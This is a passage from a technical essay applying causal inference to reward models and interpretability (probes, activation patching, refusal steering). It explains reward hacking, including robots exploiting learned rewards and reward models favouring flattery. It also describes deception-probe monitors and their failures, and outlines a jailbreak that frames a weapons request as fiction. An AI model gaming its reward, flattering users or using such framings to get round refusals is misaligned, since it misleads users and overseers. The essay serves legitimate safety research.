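Their other experiment used HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one part, judges decided which responses to ordinary requests were more helpful. In the other, they decided which responses to prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour were more harmless. The judge's aim therefore always matched the type of prompt. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how a judge concerned only with helpfulness would rate responses to a harmful prompt. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often aim and prompt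 type matched in training.

The experiment compared three designs. The base model receives the judge's aim as an extra input. The multihead model has a shared network that turns the text into an internal representation, and a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds another network that is trained to predict the aim from the representation, while the shared network is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt and keep whatever affects the reward. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, in per cent.

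| Training cases where aim and prompt type match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The remedies help when the training data include some mismatched cases. When there are none, both do slightly worse than the base model, though they do better on matched cases. The data then contain no information about how judges who want helpfulness respond to harmful prompts, and no architecture can supply it. Making one in ten training cases a mismatch raises the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

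These remedies also depend on knowing each judge's aim, which companies rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking judges for their reasons. They also suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, which would let researchers test by experiment how that feature affects judges' choices.

### Optimising against a reward model is an intervention

Developers use reward models to train language models, not just to predict what judges will say. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This replaces the mechanism that produces responses without changing the judges, much as giving everyone the drug replaced the doctors' decisions in the hospital example. A reward model that was accurate for the old language model's responses can therefore be wrong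 about responses from the new one.

Suppose longer answers in the training data tend to be better, because careful answers take more words. A reward model that did little more than count words would predict the human judges' choices well. But reinforcement learning rewards anything that raises the score, and it is easier to pad an answer than to write a careful one. The trained model therefore writes long, careless answers, and length no longer predicts quality. This is a case of reward hacking, where optimising an imperfect measure of what people want gives poor results by the standard they care about.

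Developers usually guard against it by subtracting a penalty from the average reward they maximise. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. This keeps the language model near the region where the reward model has data. It makes the intervention smaller but doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

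*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and clear demonstration using simulated robots. One robot had to reach a target, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of attempts. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, trained a robot on that model, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

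| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failing robots than to the successful ones, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the example attempts approached the mouth from the front. In front of the mouth, the distance between spoon and mouth rises and falls with the signed difference in their positions, which turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference instead of the distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding them.

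In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds as inputs. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance, although it raised the reward model's test accuracy only slightly.

A formula supplied the labels here, so there were no human judges to introduce confounding. Tien and colleagues generated the attempts themselves by adding random noise to an expert robot's actions. By most standards these are experimental data, but their coverage was poor, since almost none of the attempts put the spoon behind the head. Reward hacking can therefore happen even when developers have good level 2 evidence about some behaviours, if optimisation then leads to behaviours outside that evidence.

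### Building causal assumptions into the reward model

Several groups have tried to design reward models whose scores remain reliable under optimisation. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the existing methods into those that reduce the influence of irrelevant attributes and those that increase the influence of relevant ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of training pairs. In the first, one response is a version of the other that is better or worse in a single relevant attribute, such as accuracy. In the second, two responses are paired with a question that neither addresses and are labeled a tie, which trains the reward model to ignore their remaining differences. This is close to the experiment on features that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. Crome relies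 on a correct list of relevant attributes and on edits that change one attribute without changing the others.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from counterfactual invariance, a level 3 idea. A reward is invariant to length if a response would have received the same score had it been longer or shorter but otherwise the same. Testing this directly requires matched versions of each response, which Wang and colleagues consider too hard to produce because it is unclear what the 50-word version of a 100-word answer would be. They settle for statistical independence between reward and length, which invariance implies on their causal graph. During training, they sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins in the distribution of rewards. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to the responses judges chose and the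 ones they rejected.

To test it on flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the better response in 80 per cent of training pairs and the worse response in the other 20 per cent. They then trained language models against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.64 per cent, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.78 per cent.

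The conditional version can also reduce accuracy. In one test, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative after training on data that linked good reviews to a particular topic. The conditional version reduced the bias but cut average accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 74 to 58 per cent. The basic penalty removed less of the bias but raised accuracy to 88 per cent.

Although the goal is at level 3, the penalty acts on a level 1 quantity, the association between reward and length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance on their graph but does not guarantee it. On other graphs it isn't necessary. If careful writers tend to give longer answers, a reward that responded only to care would still rise with length, and forcing reward to be independent of length would mark down good answers for being long. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025),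 in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, similarly worry that the penalty may distort the reward by bringing the scores of responses that really differ closer together.

Li and colleagues' method penalises the mutual information between the reward model's internal representation and a label such as "the chosen response is the longer one". To test it on formatting, they added a small number of misleading pairs, about 2 per cent of the total, in which a response with bold text or lists was marked as better than an otherwise identical one. An ordinary reward model then favoured bold text 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent of the time. With the penalty, both figures were within about two points of the ideal 50 per cent.

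The correlation between reward and length fell less, from 0.533 to 0.468. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better, but the correlation alone doesn't distinguish this from a bias toward length.

### Who decides which causes count?

Both penalties need someone to name the unwanted attribute in advance, which takes more than causal knowledge. If judges pick longer answers because they are longer, then length is a cause of their labels, and a reward model that learns this has learned a true causal effect. For this reason, the graph that Wang and colleagues use has an arrow directly from the unwanted attribute to the label. Removing the effect means deciding that the judges' preference for length should not count. Developers would still have to make that decision even if a perfect experiment showed how strongly length sways judges.

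Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming any attributes. Their system, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal. Only the causal part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can hold. A separate network is trained to predict the judges' preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make this impossible. Another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

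CausalRM picked the better of two responses in 85.6 per cent of pairs from unfamiliar maths benchmarks, compared with 83.0 per cent for a standard reward model. The difference was larger after reinforcement learning, when language models trained against CausalRM got 89.6 per cent of answers right on those benchmarks, compared with 83.1 per cent for those trained against the standard reward model. As training went on, accuracy on familiar problems tracked the predicted reward with CausalRM, but fell to varying degrees with the other reward models in the comparison. This is good evidence because training a language model against a reward model is the intervention that tends to break reward models.

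The team also compared CausalRM with the independence penalty from Wang and colleagues. They grouped responses by length and found that the standard deviation of average reward across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for the penalty. This is again a level 1 measurement, because the groups contain different responses and may differ in more than length. Their test for flattery is closer to an experiment, since it adds a stock opening phrase to existing responses. After training on data where the phrase went with the better response, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on familiar dialogue data, while a standard reward model lost 11.4.

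It is less clear that the part called causal is in fact causal. The training signal is still the judges' labels. If length helps to predict those labels, the network that predicts them from the non-causal part will use it, and training will then remove it from that part. The only other place for it is the causal part, where it can influence the reward. The limit on information encourages the system to drop weak or redundant cues, and removing that limit cut accuracy on unfamiliar maths benchmarks by 4.5 points. But training will tend to keep a cue that predicts labels well, whether or not anyone would endorse it. No stated assumption guarantees that the split will separate causes from mere correlates, so the case for CausalRM depends on its test results. In the flattery test, the phrase also appeared on some of the rejected responses, so the training data contained exceptions to learn from.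 The results from HH-RLHF suggest that learning to ignore a cue would be much harder without such exceptions.

### The biases that remain

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. None of the five used the causal methods above, so the results are not direct evidence of how well those methods work, but they give an idea of what a causal method would have to fix.

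Many of the tests are interventions on the text. To study length, Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477 words while keeping them correct. They then checked how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. The oldest model did better when the correct solution was long, showing the familiar bias towards length. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this bias, but had reversed it instead. Those models did worse when the correct solution was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

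The reward models also had biases unrelated to length. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6 per cent. Scores also varied by 2 to 28 per cent depending on the correct answer's position in a list of options. All five models tended to favour or penalise text that resembled the output of particular language models, though this effect was weak on average.

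Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They took the average difference in activations between, for example, hedged and direct answers, and removed that component from the reward model's final layer. This worked for length and uncertainty, and for position in most of the models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a point. Like the penalties, the method only works on biases that someone has already noticed, because it needs examples of each one.

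Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a remark to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the component for agreement with the user from the activations could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

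Counterfactual invariance would not solve this problem either, because it applies only to attributes that should never affect the reward. Padding and bold text are fairly close to being such attributes, but agreement with the user is not, since a response that agrees with a correct user is usually correct. To score agreement properly, a reward model has to determine whether the user is right.

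## What do probes, activation patching and steering each establish?

A reward model's score or a chat model's refusal of a harmful request does not show how the network produced it, so researchers read or change the network's activations to find out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's levels to work out which claims each kind of experiment can support, with refusal as their running example. One of their three questions is about a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals.

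| Level | Question | Quantity | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Probability of refusal given the activations | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| 2 | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Probability of refusal when researchers set the activations | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
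| 3 | The model complied with one jailbroken prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | The response to that prompt had the activations been different | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Probes address questions about association, while activation patching and steering address questions about intervention. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another.

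### A probe that predicts refusal

To build a refusal probe, researchers run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and save one layer's activations h for each prompt. They then fit a simple classifier, typically P(refusal|h) = σ(w·h + b), where w holds one weight for each number in h. If the classifier is highly accurate on new prompts, refusal is decodable from that layer.

Probing doesn't change anything in the network, so the result fits more than one causal explanation. Later layers might use h to determine whether the model refuses. Alternatively, an earlier layer might detect violent language, which affects h and separately leads to refusal. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases, but changing h would change refusals only in the first. This is the same problem as with the two coin models, with violent language as the confounder.

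Even when a probe is used only for prediction, its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied deception probes, which developers would like to use as monitors. The probes picked up spurious correlations and flagged honest responses as deceptive, even in simple scenarios. The choice of instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance.

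AUC, the performance measure used here, is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A single general-purpose probe improved AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108, but that figure depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could get close to the larger improvement if they knew in advance which type of deception to expect.

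A monitor only has to predict, so level 1 evidence is the right kind for it, as long as the prompts in deployment resemble those in training. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Information that the model does not use

In a hypothetical case, an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers use only the first. If the second encodes whether the prompt is in French, a probe can detect French perfectly, but changing that number will never affect the output. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have plenty of room for information that later layers don't use.

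In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues devised a way to check for this. They trained a linear probe to read some property from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words.

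Probes detected whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 per cent. But removing detailed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word was a plural noun, reduced it to 12 per cent. Some of that fall came simply from deleting 585 directions, since deleting the same number at random reduced accuracy to 56 per cent. The rest is good evidence that BERT used parts of speech. Joshi and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect, but that result was for phrase boundaries.

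This is a level 2 experiment, despite the word "counterfactual" in the paper's subtitle, because it measures the average effect of a change over many words. It also tests only whether the part of the network after the change uses the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the phrase boundaries.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports a more recent case. Its prompts have an unstated requirement that rules out the tempting answer. For example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and walking would leave the car at home. Probes distinguished these prompts from versions without the requirement with 94.5 per cent accuracy in the open model Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, also an open model.

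They then took the activations from a prompt that stated the requirement outright and copied them into a run where it was only implied, at the last position in the prompt and in the layer where the probe had worked best. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by nearly 600 (6.4 nats, or natural-log units). In GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the odds by about 7 per cent, well within the noise.

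The contrast shows that probes can be similarly accurate even when the effects are very different, but it does not quite establish the claim in the paper's title for GPT-OSS-20B. Later layers could still get the information from other positions in the prompt, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers at once might work where patching one did not. The two kinds of prompt also differ in wording, so the probe may have detected the wording rather than the requirement.

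### Why sparse autoencoder features are level 1 evidence

A probe looks for a property that somebody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" out of a large dictionary and then to reconstruct the original from them. For an activation a, with encoder φ and decoder ψ, training minimises the average of

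‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Researchers or a language model then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that is active mainly on harmful requests might get the label "harmful request".

All of this uses activations recorded from ordinary runs, so it is level 1 evidence. Joshi and colleagues add that this evidence does not identify a unique set of features. Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could mix its features in any reversible way and have the decoder undo the mixing, with no loss of accuracy. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, and another might blend them. The penalty favours some solutions, but several can still score about equally well. Labels are a weak check, because a label can score well at predicting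 a feature's activity even on random structure.

More data of the same kind may not help. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training texts, those texts can't be used to separate them. Adding texts in which one changes without the other can make them separable, and Joshi and colleagues point to methods that provably recover separate concepts under assumptions about this kind of variation. But recovering a concept doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing that takes a level 2 experiment, in which researchers change the feature and observe the output.

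### Activation patching, step by step

The best-known example of patching comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

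They measured the logit difference, the score the model gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". It averaged 3.56 over their sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. A basic patching experiment then goes as follows:

1. Write a corrupted version of the sentence that removes the information needed for the task, for example by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie.
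2. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the output of one head.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
4. Record how much the logit difference changes.
5. Repeat for other heads and many other sentences, and average the results for each head.

The result is the average change in the logit difference under do(head output = its value on the corrupted sentence). This is a level 2 (interventional) quantity. Because the experimenter sets the head's output, no confounder can produce the measured change.

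Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching in which the change can reach the output only by chosen routes. Patching the direct route to the output revealed three heads that strongly favoured the right name. These heads mostly attended to that name and copied it, so the team called them Name Movers. Two other heads pushed against the right name. Working backwards from the Name Movers, the team then found four heads that turned the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. The full circuit of 26 heads finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

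If this account is right and the circuit works by detecting repetition, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model give the wrong name a higher probability in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for the ordinary sentences. Adding a sentence about John didn't have this effect. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the account than another patching experiment on the old ones.

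The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching traces only the differences between the two prompts. If both prompts repeat a name, components that detect repetition will not show up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also change with the method of corruption and the measure of success. A patching result therefore describes the effect of a particular change on a particular set of prompts.

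### Sufficient or necessary?

Researchers can patch activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. They can also patch activations from a corrupted run into a clean one to test whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and use logic gates to show why their results can differ.

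Suppose one component of a chat model detects dangerous topics and another detects requests for instructions. Both are active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones.

| How the model decides | Copy one component from the harmful run into the harmless run | Copy one component from the harmless run into the harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if both are active | Still answers, so neither is sufficient | Stops refusing, so each is necessary |
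| Refuses if either is active | Starts refusing, so each is sufficient | Still refuses, so neither is necessary |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss both components in one of the two models.

Joshi and colleagues are stricter, saying that patching establishes only sufficiency, because necessity is a level 3 claim that a particular output would have been different without the component. The disagreement is partly about what "necessity" means. Noising shows whether removing a component reduces refusals on average, which is a level 2 question, but it is a level 3 question whether the component was necessary for one particular refusal. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend testing in both directions.

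### When other components make up the difference

Wang and colleagues also ablated all three Name Movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages that held no information about the right name. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, now supplied the name. Someone who started with this experiment might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but does not test this.

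*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes something similar in larger models, where a later attention layer appears to take over when researchers ablate an earlier one. A component's direct contribution to the output then differs from how much the output changes without it, though both measure the component's importance. In a simple example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference, but ablating it reduces the difference by only 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the network make up the other 0.3, an effect known as self-repair.

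The usual interpretation is that a backup component switched on and added 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the second component was already active, offsetting part of the head's effect. In the example, it would have been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head's signal, and would have stopped when the signal disappeared. They call such a component a counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish the two explanations, because the output falls by 0.2 in both.

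Varying the signal gradually can help distinguish a backup from a counterweight. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. They fitted a straight line to each component's contribution at three signal strengths, and the lines predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. In the names circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may have a different explanation.

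Patching one component at a time has a further blind spot, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, describe mathematically. Let a be the output of an early head and b the output of a later head that reads it. Both are normally 0, and b always takes the same value as a unless someone overrides it. Consider two hypotheses about the model's final score:

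- Score = a + b
- Score = a + b + a(b − a)

If a researcher changes a to 1, b also becomes 1, and both hypotheses predict a score of 2. If the researcher changes only b to 1 and a stays at 0, both predict 1. The extra term is zero in every experiment that patches one head at a time. Setting a to 1 and b to 3 together distinguishes the hypotheses, because the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 6. With more heads, more interactions can go undetected. For networks with linear connections and formulas up to the third degree, single patches miss 30 per cent of the dimensions of the space of possible formulas when there are two heads, and 71 per cent when there are five.

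In practice the interaction may be small. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing experiments on one connection in the names circuit, changing an upstream head while controlling the output of a Name Mover. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by 2.62 per cent of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They describe the result as exploratory, but for this connection, the effect measured with one patch seems to stay nearly the same when the upstream head changes.

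### Steering a model towards refusal

Researchers usually get a steering vector, v, by taking the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering an activation h with strength α is the intervention do(h = h + αv). If refusals increase with α, then v can be used to control refusal under the conditions tested.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calls one direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, because removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a multi-dimensional cone containing infinitely many directions that control refusal. Successfully steering with one direction therefore can't show that it is the only one that controls refusal.

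Steering could also change refusals by disturbing the network in a general way, so the experiment needs a control. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a controlled test on eight models. Adding each model's own refusal direction raised refusals by 0.04 to 0.39, where 1 would mean going from never refusing to always refusing. Adding half as much always had a smaller effect. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 0.02. They still had less effect than the refusal direction when made strong enough to disturb responses to benign prompts equally. Subtracting the refusal direction also undid 41 to 92 per cent of the increase in refusals caused by inserting certain words into a prompt.

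This is good level 2 evidence that the direction matters and that general disruption does not explain the effect. It is harder to show that the direction represents refusal specifically and not, say, caution or a perception of danger. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls researchers need before they can attribute an effect to the concept a direction is labelled with. One candidate is a vector built from the same examples with the signs of the differences flipped at random, but this vector may still point partly in the target direction, which would make it a poor control.

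Average effects can also hide a lot of variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests by Tan and colleagues, in which the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended for a significant share of them. Effects were also smaller when the researchers added instructions they had not used to make the vectors.

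More recent benchmarks try to measure whether steering would be usable in a deployed system. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) covers eight behaviours, including refusal. It requires a method to control the behaviour, preserve the model's other abilities and withstand changes to the prompt at the same steering strength. Some methods that look successful on clean prompts fail these combined tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists known side effects, such as less coherent text and reduced capability, and notes that each existing benchmark covers only some of them.

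Reliable control may be enough for a developer who only wants more refusals. To support the claim that the model has an internal variable for refusal, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works across different kinds of prompt, affects little besides refusal, and combines with the model's other computations as a causal model of refusal predicts.

### One jailbroken prompt

Suppose a model normally refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but somebody gets the instructions by asking for a scene in a novel. An investigator wants to know whether steering would have prevented this. This is a level 3 question because it concerns one run in which the model is already known to have complied.

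Average results do not show whether steering would have stopped a particular jailbreak, just as a drug trial does not show which survivors would have died without the drug. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from 20 to 50 per cent. Some inputs respond in the wrong direction, so steering may also have turned some refusals into compliance. Of the jailbreaks that originally succeeded, it would therefore have stopped between 37.5 per cent (if it reversed no refusals) and 62.5 per cent (if it reversed them all).

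An investigator can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and add a steering vector. If the model now refuses, this suggests that steering would have caused a refusal in the original run. Joshi and colleagues regard most such patching results as level 2 (interventional) evidence described in counterfactual terms, because the experiments lack an explicit model of what to hold fixed. It is debatable how much is missing when the network's weights are known.

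Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't explain why the jailbreak worked, because many other changes to the activations might also have produced a refusal. The fictional setting may have weakened a signal that the request was harmful, or left that signal intact and strengthened a tendency to follow instructions. Adding enough of the refusal vector could produce a refusal in either case. The result also doesn't show that steering would stop another jailbreak, which may work differently.

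### Do papers claim more than their methods support?

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Their pilot study covered 50 papers and 186 claims, of which they could score 185. They gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording. Probing counted as level 1 and patching as level 2. The verb "predicts" counted as level 1, "mediates" as level 2 and "encodes" as level 3.

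The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5 per cent of claims (95 per cent confidence interval: 44 to 63 per cent). It was one level too high in 41.1 per cent and two levels too high in 12.4 per cent. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowered the total to 47.0 per cent. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

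Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of annotations under human supervision, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The second figure is below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims judged to go too far ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent depending on the model, and was 41.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 when it worked from a fixed prompt without supervision. The confidence interval reflects the sampling of papers but not this disagreement, so it understates the uncertainty.

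Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader might take the words to mean, and coded "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". One paper they used to calibrate the annotation was worded well above the level of its method, yet several groups had replicated its findings.

The treatment of "encodes" is the most doubtful part of the scheme. Many researchers use the word to mean that information is present, which is a level 1 claim. Others mean that the model uses the information, which is a level 2 claim of the kind that amnesic probing tests. Level 3 claims are about what would have happened in a particular run, and neither meaning refers to that. Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the word, because the checklist for authors at the end of their paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example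 of an associational claim.

The phrase "the circuit" implies that no other circuit would do, which patching usually can't establish. But as Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, this is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a difference in level.

These choices have a large effect on the headline figure. Only 36 of the claims rested on level 1 methods, and the rest rested on level 2 methods. If the highest level for wording had been 2, only those 36 could have counted as overstated. The 23 claims that were two levels too high would still count, along with at most 13 others, so the total would be between 12 and 20 per cent. Some of the excluded claims, especially those about uniqueness, would still be overstated. But most of the reported gap is between levels 2 and 3, where the coding is hardest to defend.

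## If a network's weights are known, is there still a gap between intervention and counterfactual?

One reason Pearl gives for putting counterfactuals on a separate level is that we can't rerun an experiment on people who received a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed and see the new output. If Pearl's reason were the only one, levels 2 and 3 would merge for networks, and patching would answer counterfactual questions about individual runs.

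Knowing a network's weights removes the gap between intervention and counterfactual for some questions. It depends on whether the question is about the network's activations, a human concept, or text that the network produced by random sampling.

### The weights as structural equations

A structural causal model needs an equation for each variable, and a trained network already has these equations, because its weights specify how each layer's activations are computed from earlier ones. Suppose a toy network has one input x, one activation h = 2x + 1 and a score s = 3h − 4, and it refuses when s is positive. If x = 1, then h is 3 and s is 5, so the network refuses. If h had been 1 instead, the last equation would have given s = −1, and the network would not have refused. A real network has billions of parameters, but the same kind of calculation applies.

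Computing a counterfactual normally starts with inferring the background factors from what happened. Here the only background factor is the input, which the researcher already has. Patching performs the remaining steps, which are to replace the activation and recompute the output. A researcher who knows a network's weights knows its true structural causal model in full. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) observes that researchers in practice almost never have such complete knowledge of the model they study.

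This assumes that the model behaves deterministically, for example by always choosing the most likely next word. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone agrees that, in this case, running the model on a different prompt shows what it would have written if it had been given that prompt instead.

Rerunning can also answer questions that averages leave open. In the earlier jailbreak example, the two refusal rates gave only a range for the share of successful jailbreaks that steering would have stopped. If the model is deterministic, a researcher can run every prompt with and without steering and count the successful jailbreaks that become refusals.

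### Activations and human concepts

Joshi and colleagues are more doubtful. They think that, without controlled supervision, claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable. They also think that most patching experiments lack the structural model a counterfactual needs. I think both claims are too strong for raw activations in a deterministic network, because the weights are the structural model and anyone can run the intervention and observe the result.

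The objection is much stronger when a question involves a human concept. For example, an investigator might ask whether the model would have refused the earlier jailbreak, which asked for weapon instructions as a scene in a novel, if it had recognised the request as dangerous. The network has no variable labelled "recognised as dangerous", so the weights don't determine which activations to change. The investigator could copy activations from a run on a blunter version of the request, or add a steering vector, at one layer or at several. Each rerun shows exactly what the model does under that change, but the results may differ between changes.

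Choosing between them requires a claim about how the concept corresponds to activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that methods for recovering concepts traditionally assume that a true set of concepts generated the data, while interpretability researchers have no true labels to check against.

We also can't determine from the weights alone whether the model would have answered if the user had been a child. A child would probably have worded the request differently, and the network contains no equation for how its users write. Changing "I am 35" to "I am 12" in the prompt tests only the effect of that edit.

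### Two refusal rates, three answers

The weights also don't include the source of randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one.

Suppose a model refuses a particular prompt 50 per cent of the time without steering and 80 per cent with it. In one run without steering, the model complied. What is the chance that steering would have made it refuse in that run? For simplicity, assume the sampler draws a single random number u between 0 and 1 for each run.

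- **Shared noise.** The model refuses if u is below 0.5 without steering, and if u is below 0.8 with it. Since the model complied, u was at least 0.5. Steering would have changed the outcome if u was between 0.5 and 0.8, and the chance of that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.
- **Independent noise.** The steered model would have drawn a fresh number, so the chance is 80 per cent.
- **Opposed noise.** Without steering, the model refuses if u is below 0.5, but with steering it refuses if u is at least 0.2. Every u that led to compliance would have led to refusal, so the chance is 100 per cent.

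The table shows what share of all runs would fall into each group.

| Noise | Refuses either way | Refuses only with steering | Refuses only without steering | Complies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Opposed | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

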